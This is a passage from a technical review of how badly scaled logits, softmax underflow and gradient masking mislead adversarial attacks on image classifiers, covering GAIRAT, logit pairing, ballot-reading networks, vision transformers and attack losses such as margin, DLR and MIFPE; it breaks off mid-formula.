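Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the cross-entropy loss in training. They argued that it lets a network's internal features, the outputs h of the layer before the logits, spread out too thinly. They expected tight clusters to help because each image would then have many similar training examples around it. Their method has two steps:

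1. Before training, choose a fixed centre μ_i for each class. All the centres have length 10 and point as far away from one another as possible.
2. Train the network to bring each image's features close to the centre of its class y, using the loss ½‖h − μ_y‖².

This loss has no exponentials, so large values don't cause trouble in training, but they do when someone attacks the network with cross-entropy. For a closely related loss, Pang and colleagues give a softmax form whose logits are h·μ_i, the inner product of the features h and each centre μ_i. With ten classes, the inner product of two different centres is −100/9, or about −11.1. If an image's features match their centre exactly, the correct logit is 100, the others are about −11.1, and the margin is about 111.1. This is above the 32-bit threshold of about 104, so the image has no cross-entropy gradient.

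Pang and colleagues recognised that cross-entropy was a poor loss for attacking these networks, so they ran PGD on their own loss. Croce and Hein later tested one of the networks, the ResNet-110 whose logits they divided by a million. This network had no adversarial training, and the attacks used ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, original logits | 90.2% |
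| PGD on the new loss, as Pang and colleagues reported | 31.4% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by 10⁶, step ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by 10⁶, step ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | 0.3% |

The FAB attack uses differences between logits and gives the same result at any scale. Croce and Hein concluded that the new loss alone is an ineffective defence. We can't infer the size of the logits from the divisor of a million. If the margins were around 111, dividing by 100 would have been enough to bring them down to about 1.

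Softmax underflow can't explain the 31.4%, because the new loss doesn't suffer from it. One likely problem is that the attack only pushes the features away from the correct centre, regardless of direction. If the features start at the centre and move 5 units, the loss rises from 0 to 12.5 whichever way they go. But moving straight outwards increases the margin from 111 to 167, which makes the image harder to misclassify, while moving towards another class's centre reduces the margin to 37.

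Pang and colleagues also described an attack objective that avoids this problem. It subtracts the loss for the correct class from the loss for the nearest wrong class. Because all the centres have the same length, the squared terms cancel and the difference equals the margin, h·μ_y − h·μ_i. For their main PGD results, however, they used only the distance from the correct centre or, in targeted attacks, from the target's centre.

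They checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network at many nearby points. On a smaller network, accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of points, which brought it closer to the 25% accuracy under PGD. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real. But they had adapted their attacks to the new loss, and two attacks that follow the same loss can give similar results even when that loss causes both to miss adversarial examples.

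### An easy two-class task

Mahmood and colleagues tested networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The networks had no defence, no binary weights and no unusual loss. One training set contained 42,679 small greyscale images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, and the networks classified such images almost perfectly.

Perfect training accuracy removes the usual limit on the size of the logits. Suppose 1,000 training images all have a margin of 1, and training can multiply the logits by any α. The loss on each image is log(1 + e^{−α}), which keeps falling as α grows, so no finite α is best. If the network instead gets one of the images wrong, with a margin of −1, the loss on that image grows with α. The total loss is then lowest at α = log 999, or about 6.9, so one mistake in a thousand is enough to keep the scale moderate. Mahmood and colleagues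 traced the zero gradients to rounding and did not study why the logits had grown, but perfect training accuracy is a likely reason.

In their ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the first PGD gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled and all 500 blank bubbles tested. The average confidences were 1.0 for the correct class and 0.0 for the other. A second training set added 423,703 artificial marks near the borderline between blank and filled. The same architecture trained on this set had zero gradients for only 23 filled and 156 blank bubbles. This fits the explanation, but the small convolutional network hardly changed. Its gradients were zero for all 500 filled bubbles with the original training set and for 498 with the second.

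To get around the zeros, Mahmood and colleagues adapted the DLR loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits so that their scale cancels. The standard version uses the third-largest logit, which doesn't exist in a two-class task. They kept only the numerator:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) = −m

The size of this loss still depends on α, but its gradient, −α∇m, does not pass through the softmax. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient therefore takes the same steps at any normal scale. If the denominator used the second-largest logit, the loss for a correctly classified image would be −m/m = −1 everywhere, and its gradient would be zero.

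They compared this loss with cross-entropy in APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows robust accuracy at four values of ε.

| Network and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | −m | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
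| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | −m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | −m | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Several of the cross-entropy results can't be true robust accuracies. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value and replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so no classifier can have 100% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also can't rise with ε, since a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does.

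The results for small changes are less clear-cut. The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks kept 100% accuracy at ε = 4/255 under both losses, so it may really resist changes of that size. When the training data also included borderline marks, the same architecture looked partly robust under cross-entropy but actually had no robustness.

Even a modest error in such a measurement matters for elections. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a two-candidate race with a two-point margin, in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. The trailing candidate could win if specially printed ballots fooled the classifier on 10% of bubbles that look empty, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then showed two choices submitted them anyway.

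In 2020, Gupta and Ajanthan described vanishing gradients in binary networks, whose designers restrict the weights to save memory and computation, not to defend against attacks. This is an earlier example of gradient masking in classifiers without a defence, which Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe.

### Softmaxes inside a vision transformer

A softmax can also saturate inside a network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in attention blocks. Each block scores how relevant the patches are to one another, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to mix information from the patches. If one score is much larger than the rest, its weight rounds to 1 and the others can underflow to 0. The arithmetic is the same as in the final layer, but this isn't logit scaling because the scores are not the classifier's logits.

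In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), Jain and Dutta measured the gap between the two largest scores in the transformer ViT-B16. Their plots extend to gaps of about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. The larger gaps are well beyond the 32-bit threshold.

Saturated attention removes only the part of the gradient that an attacker would use to redirect the network's attention. The rest can still travel back through the patches' contents and through connections that bypass the attention step. The effect should therefore be smaller than at the final layer, and Jain and Dutta's results fit this.

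Their simplest repair multiplies all the attention scores by a fixed factor. For an adversarially trained transformer on CIFAR-10, a factor of 0.01 lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 61.10% to 59.43%. Their full method, Adaptive Attention Scaling, finds a separate factor for each block. It uses ten gradient steps to choose factors that make the altered network's internal features differ as much as possible from the original's, then attacks the altered network. This lowered accuracy to 58.01%. Running ordinary PGD for 1,000 steps still left accuracy above 58.01%.

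The comparison has a problem that final-layer scaling avoids, because scaling the attention scores produces a different classifier with different adversarial examples. A block multiplies each patch's content by its attention weight and adds the results, so changing the weights changes the output even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose two patches have scores of 2 and 1 and contents of 10 and 0. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, which gives an output of 7.3. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 changes the weights to 0.52 and 0.48, and the output falls to 5.2.

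Jain and Dutta acknowledge that their scaling changes the network's function. They report accuracy on unaltered images of 87.43% for the original network, 87.01% with the fixed factor and 87.31% with the adaptive factors. Because they report these figures next to the robust accuracies, they seem to have tested the adversarial images on the altered network too. If so, part of the improvement may come from attacking a slightly weaker classifier. Testing every image on the original network, as Brendel and Bethge did with their low-gain networks, would show whether it does.

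The underflow explanation is also harder to assess because accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 1.2 percentage points. That drop is surprisingly small if the transformer depends on its attention weights, since a factor of 0.0001 would shrink even a gap of 1,000 to 0.1 and make the attention almost uniform.

This objection applies less to their training results. They applied the adaptive scaling at intervals during adversarial training and evaluated the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. For PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.14% to 56.61%, and the gap between accuracy under ordinary PGD and under AutoAttack shrank from 6.0 percentage points to 1.5. Controlling the attention scores seems to make the network more robust and easier to evaluate, though this doesn't prove that underflow was the original cause.

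### What the causes have in common

In the final-layer cases, training did not keep the logits at a scale that suited the attack. The saturation penalty pushed them away from zero, binary weights made the sums large, and the fixed centres set a large margin in advance. On the ballot images, ordinary cross-entropy was enough to make the logits too large, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal the problem, since it is the same at every scale.

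Training can also continue normally while attacks fail, because the two need gradients on different images. In cross-entropy training, the network learns mainly from images it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and the gradients on those images remain large. An attack starts from images the network already classifies correctly, where the gradients vanish.

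## Can logits that are too small also mislead an attack?

Logits that are too small can mislead an attack. The gradient doesn't vanish, but it can point in a poor direction. In that case, an attack that multiplies the logits by a factor above 1 finds adversarial examples that the ordinary attack misses.

### What happens as α approaches zero

In the gradient formula derived earlier, each wrong class i contributes ∇(z_i − z_y), weighted by its probability at scale α. As α approaches 0, all the scaled logits approach 0 and every probability approaches 1/K. The gradient divided by α then approaches

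(1/K) Σ_{i≠y} ∇(z_i − z_y) = ((K − 1)/K) · ∇(z̄ − z_y)

where z̄ is the average logit of the wrong classes. The attack therefore tries to raise all the wrong logits together, however far behind some of them are. To change the decision, it only needs to raise one of them above the correct logit.

As α approaches zero, the gradient shrinks in proportion to α, not exponentially. At α = 0.001 it is very roughly a thousandth of its usual size, which a 32-bit float can easily represent, so FGSM and PGD, which use only the gradient's sign, still take full-sized steps. With two classes, α doesn't affect the gradient's direction, so small logits can mislead these attacks only when there are at least three classes.

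Suppose a picture of a cat has the logits 10, 9 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. Dog is the near class and fox the far one. The attacker can change two pixels by up to 0.1 each, and the logits respond linearly:

- dog minus cat = −1 + 8δ_1 + 4δ_2
- fox minus cat = −10 − 24δ_1 + 4δ_2

Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the dog logit to 0.2 above the cat logit, so an adversarial example exists. But brightening the first pixel also lowers the fox logit steeply. PGD brightens that pixel only if the ratio of dog's weight to fox's, which is e^{9α}, is greater than three. The table shows where PGD ends up if it starts at the original picture.

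| α | Dog's weight ÷ fox's weight | First pixel | Dog minus cat after the attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | darker | −1.4 | cat |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | darker | −1.4 | cat |
| 1 | 8,100 | brighter | 0.2 | dog |
| 10 | 10³⁹ | brighter | 0.2 | dog |
| 200 | both round to 0 | unchanged | −1 | cat |

The attack fails at both ends of the table, but only the failure in the last row comes from rounding. At α = 0.1, PGD raises the loss from 0.821 to 0.857, the highest value within the limit, while the loss at the adversarial example is only 0.842. More steps or restarts can't help, because PGD has already maximized the loss and the input with the highest loss isn't adversarial.

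Whether a network's logits are too small depends on how far the runner-up's logit leads those of the other wrong classes. If the other wrong classes tie, the runner-up has more weight in the gradient than all of them combined once α times its lead exceeds log(K − 2), which is about 2.1 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. Below this threshold the attack may still work, because every term in the gradient also pushes the correct logit down.

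An attacker can also avoid the averaging by targeting the second most likely class. In the example, an attack that targets the class "dog" brightens the first pixel at every α. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that targeting the second most likely class generally worked better than rescaling the logits. The paper addressed losses that were too close to zero, so it supports the argument about small logits only indirectly.

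Some published defences have small logits. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared 19 models and singled out four for which PGD on cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. One of the four had unusually large logits, and another had logits close to zero. The paper suggests that the second model's loss may change too little between steps. But signed steps don't depend on the size of the change, so a poor step direction is a more likely cause.

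### GAIRAT

The best-documented case is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training gives every image the same weight. Zhang and colleagues argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all the adversarial images, so training should concentrate on images near a class boundary. Their method has three steps:

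1. Run ten steps of PGD on each training image and count k, the number of steps before which the network still classifies it correctly.
2. Give the image the weight w = (1 + tanh(5 − k))/2.
3. Divide the weights by their sum over the batch, and multiply each adversarial image's loss by its weight.

An image that the network gets wrong from the start has k = 0 and a weight of 0.99995. The weight falls to 0.5 at k = 5 and to 0.000045 at k = 10, where the image survives the whole attack. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one that survives. In the main experiment, the weighting began halfway through training.

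At the end of training on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 53.76% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's accuracy on unaltered images was only about one point lower.

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues challenged this result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* in March 2021. They retrained GAIRAT and multiplied its logits by α inside the PGD attack. They also attacked an ordinary adversarially trained network and one trained with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which uses milder adversarial images. The stronger attack in the table uses 40 steps and five random starts.

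| Training | 20 steps, α = 1 | 20 steps, α = 10 | Stronger attack, α = 1 | Stronger attack, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by 10 removed its advantage and left it less robust than the other two networks were at α = 1. When Hitaj and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 100, the two comparison networks were weakest at α = 1 and GAIRAT was weakest at α = 10. The α = 1 figures come from the earlier papers, so GAIRAT's fall of 9.87 points doesn't compare two attacks on exactly the same network. Hitaj and colleagues' summary gives a similar fall, from 55% to 44%.

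### Did the attack restore a vanished gradient?

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits gives the attack a stronger gradient, "thereby restoring the gradient flow" from the loss to the image. The derivation contradicts this. Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by 10 would have made underflow worse if its gradients had underflowed because the logits were too large. If the logits were small, the gradient was small but usable, since PGD discards its size. Ordinary PGD also cut GAIRAT's accuracy from 85.49% to 53.76%, so the gradient can't have been zero for nearly all images.

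The mistake seems to come from a difference in notation. Hitaj and colleagues cite a graph by Croce and Hein in which a larger α leaves fewer zeros in the gradient. But Croce and Hein divide the logits by α, so their graph shows that shrinking the logits removes zeros. This supports shrinking logits that are too large, rather than enlarging logits that are too small.

Measurements in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) fit the small-logit explanation. On adversarial versions of the training images, a large network's average margin was 6.96 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.72 after GAIRAT. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises these margins to about 70 and 7. A margin of 70 is well above 16.6, the point where the 32-bit gradient loses the term for the correct class, so the attack on the ordinary network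 should become less effective. A margin of 7 is well below that point, and the larger scale gives the nearest class more weight. The explanation is well supported but not directly tested, because these networks differ slightly from the ones that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, and Hitaj and colleagues published no count of zero gradients for GAIRAT.

GAIRAT's weighting probably made the logits small. Correctly classified images increase the scale of the logits during training, as in the ballot example, and GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight.

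In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues had already reported that GAIRAT's robust accuracy on a smaller network fell to around 40% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the gradient of the margin. They blamed a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and left the question for future work. They also reported 59.64% under AutoAttack for a related network, but it was trained on 500,000 extra images and on Carlini–Wagner examples as well as PGD ones. Its loss gave weight w to an image's PGD version and 1 − w to its Carlini–Wagner version, so every image had the same total weight. The method it was built on, which didn't use the reweighting, scored 59.53%.

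### MAIL and the limits of one scale factor

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attributes GAIRAT's weakness to the step count k, which takes only a few values and depends on the path PGD follows. The paper's method, MAIL, instead bases an image's weight on the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability. The researchers combined MAIL with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, which trains for accuracy on unaltered images and for similar predictions on their altered versions. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network.

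| Training | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT gained 6 points under PGD but lost more than 11 under AutoAttack, so it was less robust than the method it was meant to improve. MAIL avoided most of that loss, but its 6-point gain under PGD also disappeared under AutoAttack. Combined with TRADES, MAIL did better, gaining 2.5 points under AutoAttack, though only 0.5 on a larger network. One possible reason it did better is that this version leaves the ordinary cross-entropy loss on unaltered images unweighted, so easy images still push the logits up.

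Kanai and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained their own 18-layer networks. GAIRAT's robust accuracy was 62.0% under PGD, 40.0% when PGD followed the gradient of the margin, and 37.7% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training gave 52.5%, 50.0% and 48.0%. GAIRAT's accuracy was also lower under SPSA (47.4%), which estimates gradients from queries, than under PGD, which uses the true gradient. Kanai and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking.

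They then repeated the scaling attack with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Accuracy tended to fall as α rose for both GAIRAT and MAIL. AutoAttack produced lower accuracy still, so they concluded that the scaling attack "is not the worst-case attack". This is unsurprising, because the scaling attack uses the same factor for every image, while an image with a runner-up far ahead of the other wrong classes needs a smaller factor than one with several close rivals. AutoAttack also combines several kinds of search.

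Kanai and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's resistance to PGD to its small loss gradients, but that can't be the whole explanation, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Averaging over the wrong classes may instead cause the resistance and also shrink the gradients, since the classes' contributions partly cancel when their weights are similar.

Part of GAIRAT's weakness is real and doesn't depend on the logit scale. Kanai and colleagues counted the images whose margin was smaller than ε times a sum of logit-gradient sizes. α cancels in this comparison, as it does in the margin guarantees, so it can't affect the count. The count was higher for most of the reweighting methods than for ordinary adversarial training. Small logits had therefore hidden that many images really were closer to a boundary.

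### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Earlier defences made the logits small on purpose. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs an image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing uses only unaltered images. A third method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. The paper reported that adversarial pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%, and that clean pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

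The last two methods were attractive because they need no adversarial examples, which are slow to generate. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, claimed that squeezing could match or beat adversarial training. They started from an estimate of the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class y into class i:

ε_L = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖_1

In adversarially trained networks, the numerator and denominator of ε_L were both smaller than usual, but the denominator had shrunk more. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether forcing the logits down would shrink the gradients too. Scaling the logits by a small factor α does shrink the gradients, but it shrinks the numerator and denominator equally, so α cancels out of ε_L. Any real gain has to come from a change in the shape of the function the network computes.

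They also tested label smoothing, which replaces the label's probability of 1 with a less certain target:

y_smooth = y − s(y − 1/K)

With ten classes and s = 0.95, one of their settings, the target is 0.145 for the correct class and 0.095 for each of the others. A network that matches this target exactly has a margin of only log(0.145/0.095) ≈ 0.42, and all nine wrong classes have the same weight in the attacker's gradient.

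Neither method worked alone. On MNIST, a network trained with s = 0.2 had 0% accuracy under PGD. The results looked much better when Shafahi and colleagues added random noise to the training images. One squeezed CIFAR-10 network had 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 92.68% on unaltered images, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for an adversarially trained network.

Some of Shafahi and colleagues' own results suggest that their attacks were weak. For one smoothed network, robust accuracy was 53.93% when PGD used cross-entropy and 40.68% when it used the margin, as one would expect if the gradient of cross-entropy gave PGD a poor direction. The difference was about 10 points for a second smoothed network but less than 2 points for two others. A squeezed network's accuracy fell from 52.30% to 40.94% when the attack took 1,000 steps instead of 20, which left it less robust than the adversarially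 trained network. Shafahi and colleagues called this a slight decrease and argued from plots of the loss that they had not distorted its surface.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already shown how misleading such results could be. They trained their own versions of Kannan and colleagues' defences and searched for better PGD settings. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The large steps were about 20 times the size of the small ones.

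| Training | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, the strongest attack reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% with squeezing and from 2.8% to 0% with clean pairing. Shafahi and colleagues used heavier squeezing on their CIFAR-10 networks and tested them at a smaller ε, so these figures don't directly refute their results. But one of their MNIST networks had nearly the same squeezing and noise settings as the one in the table. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 72.44%, close to the 70.6% that Mosbach and colleagues measured before they strengthened the attack.

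Small logits don't explain this failure well. Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST network had 72.39% accuracy when PGD followed the margin's gradient, almost the same as with cross-entropy. Mosbach and colleagues instead found that the loss surface contained many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't move the margin's local maxima, so an attacker needs larger steps and many restarts. Even SPSA, with a single start, left the squeezed network at 54.1% accuracy.

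### What was real in adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was more robust, though it needs adversarial examples during training. On MNIST, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.9%, 0.9 points higher than that of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues measured 10.7% accuracy under attack for pairing alone, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks.

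The gains were far smaller than those first reported. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the robust accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 41.2% to 37.0%. When half the training images were adversarial and half unaltered, pairing raised robust accuracy more, from 9.4% to 13.5%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains reflected real robustness or whether pairing had also distorted the loss surface enough to stop their strongest attack.

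## Which losses and attacks still work when the scale is wrong?

An attacker can correct a badly scaled network by multiplying its logits by a constant, as Gupta and Ajanthan did with binary networks. Other repairs use a loss or search method that makes the attack take the same steps at every scale, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a constant. These repairs differ in how much of the scale's effect they remove and in which wrong classes they push the image towards.

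### Searching for a constant

The simplest fix is to run PGD on CE(αz, y) for several values of α and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Croce and Hein tried this on the neural level sets network that Atzmon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with α set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and plotted robust accuracy next to the share of gradient entries that were zero. This is the network discussed earlier, where shrinking the logits restored a gradient that was almost entirely zero.

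The network needed such small factors because its margins are large. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) plots the gap between the two largest logits for each image. Most of this network's gaps are in the thousands, and the plot extends to about 25,000. For an image with a margin of 10,000, α = 0.1 gives αm = 1,000, which is large enough to cause underflow even in 64-bit arithmetic. At α = 0.01, αm is 100, close to the 32-bit limit. Only α = 0.001, which gives αm = 10, is comfortably below that limit.

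A constant α also has to work throughout the attack, as the margin falls from its starting value to zero. Suppose the margin starts at 10,000 and the runner-up's logit stays 500 above the third class's. With α = 0.001, the gradient is usable from the start, but the runner-up has only e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times the third class's weight, even close to the boundary. With α = 0.01, that ratio is e^5 ≈ 148, but the gradient nearly underflows at the start. The attacker can try more factors, but each one requires another full attack, and the search has to include factors above 1, since GAIRAT was weakest at α = 10.

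### The logit margin

The margin loss, or Carlini–Wagner loss, leaves out the softmax:

L = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y = −m

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Scaling the logits by α multiplies its gradient by α, so signed steps stay the same, as in the attack on the ballot networks. In the earlier two-logit example at α = 100, the gradient of the margin loss has size 200, while the gradient of cross-entropy has size 4 × 10⁻¹⁷².

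Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could in principle still mask this gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a gradient entry of 0.01 rounds to zero only when α is below about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a logit of 3 overflows only when α is above about 10³⁸. An attack that adds the raw gradient to the image would have trouble at much less extreme values of α, because its step length is proportional to α.

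A more practical weakness is that the margin loss follows only one wrong class at a time. Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel by δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, in a picture of a cat:

- dog minus cat = −1 + 5δ
- fox minus cat = −1.2 − 15δ

Dog is the runner-up, so the margin loss brightens the pixel. At δ = 0.1 the dog logit is still 0.5 below the cat logit, and the attack gets no further. Darkening the pixel to δ = −0.1 would put the fox logit 0.3 above the cat logit. Cross-entropy at α = 1 finds this adversarial example because it gives fox e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82 times dog's weight, and the fox logit responds three times as strongly to the pixel as the dog logit does. At α = 10, fox's relative weight falls to 0.14, and cross-entropy also brightens the pixel. The attack fails here because it gives a nearby class too little weight, unlike in the previous section's example, where the influence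 of a distant class caused the failure.

### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to depend only on what can affect the decision. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −2/3 for the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, and it is still −2/3 when the logits are scaled to 300, 100 and 0.

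The DLR loss also cancels a positive factor s(x) that varies with the input, which the margin loss doesn't. The proof is short:

1. A positive factor doesn't change the order of the logits, so the same classes appear in the numerator and denominator.
2. Each difference is multiplied by s(x), which cancels in the ratio.
3. This is true at every x, so the scaled and unscaled networks have the same loss as a function of the image, and therefore the same gradient.

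Step 3 removes the extra term that misled the margin attack in the earlier two-pixel example. There, m = 2, s = 1, ∇m = (−1, 0.5) and ∇s = (1, 0), and the scaled margin had the misleading gradient (1, 0.5). Suppose the correct logit is 4 above the third-largest and this gap doesn't change with the pixels. The scaled denominator then has the gradient (4, 0), and the quotient rule gives the ratio of the two gaps a gradient of

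(4 · (1, 0.5) − 2 · (4, 0)) / 4² = (−0.25, 0.125)

This is ∇m divided by 4, so the attack again correctly brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't matter either, even if that number depends on the image.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator for their two-class ballot networks. The targeted version needs four classes:

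−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents the loss from becoming constant when the target t is itself the third-ranked class.

Dividing by a second logit gap changes the direction of the attack as well as its scale. Let r be the size of the ratio, which is 2/3 for the cat photograph. For a correctly classified image, differentiating the DLR loss gives

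∇DLR = [∇z_(2) − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z_(3)] / (z_y − z_(3))

The attack raises the runner-up's logit and splits its downward push between the correct class and the third-ranked class. With logits of 10, 1 and 0.5, r is 0.95, so only 5% of that push goes to the correct class. The attack then mostly widens the gap between the runner-up and the third class, which needn't bring the image closer to the boundary. In the one-pixel example, the DLR loss leads the attack to the same mistake as the margin loss, because raising the dog logit and lowering the fox logit both require a brighter pixel.

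This might explain why the results with the DLR loss depended heavily on the step size when Croce and Hein attacked the neural level sets network. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD on the DLR loss left a robust accuracy of 57.45% with steps of ε/10 and 44.62% with steps of 2ε. With the margin loss, robust accuracy was 40.37% and 42.30%, respectively.

On other networks, the DLR loss was much better. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on 43 networks and found that the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. With APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR.

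### Dividing by the current margin

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but made the scale factor follow the image. Their loss, called MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the gap Δ between the two largest:

L = CE(z/Δ, y)

While the classifier is right, Δ equals the margin, so the rescaled margin is always 1. For example, the logits 3, 1 and 0 and the logits 300, 100 and 0 both become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. MIFPE also enlarges gaps below 1, which Yu and Xu found in a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that computes the logits from normalised features and weights.

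The program recalculates Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. If it differentiated through Δ, a two-class network would have a loss of log(1 + e^−1) for every image, and the gradient would be zero.

Because MIFPE treats Δ as a constant, it also doesn't fully remove an input-dependent factor s(x). Dividing by Δ cancels the value of s(x), but ∇s remains in the gradient because MIFPE differentiates only s(x)z. With two classes, the gradient points along −(s∇m + m∇s), as it does for the margin loss. MIFPE is therefore invariant to a constant factor α but not to s(x), while DLR is invariant to both.

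MIFPE uses all the classes and adjusts their weights as the attack proceeds. The runner-up, with logit z_(2), has exp((z_(2) − z_i)/Δ) times the weight of class i. When the margin Δ is large, classes with similar logits get similar weights, but as Δ approaches zero, nearly all the weight shifts to the runner-up. In the one-pixel example, the margin is 1, so MIFPE starts with the same weights as cross-entropy at α = 1 and darkens the pixel. The margin is also 1 in the previous section's example, with logits of 10, 9 and 0, so dog has about 8,100 times fox's weight, and that attack succeeds too.

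If two logits tie for the largest, Δ is zero and the division fails, so a program needs a safeguard at the boundary.

### What is the best factor?

MIFPE's rescaled margin of 1 was an empirical choice. Yu and colleagues replaced it in 2025 with a calculated value t*, in a loss they call T-MIFPE:

L = CE(t*z/Δ, y)

They choose t* to maximise the weight α(1 − p_y) that the gradient gives to the gap between the top two classes. They reason that a fixed rounding error matters least when the quantity it affects is largest.

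With two classes, t* is the peak from the earlier derivation, where 1 + e^t = t·e^t. Dividing by e^t gives

t = 1 + e^−t

This equation has no elementary closed-form solution, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. Starting from t = 1, substitution gives 1.37, 1.25, 1.29 and then 1.28, which is correct to two decimal places.

For any number of classes, the published formula is

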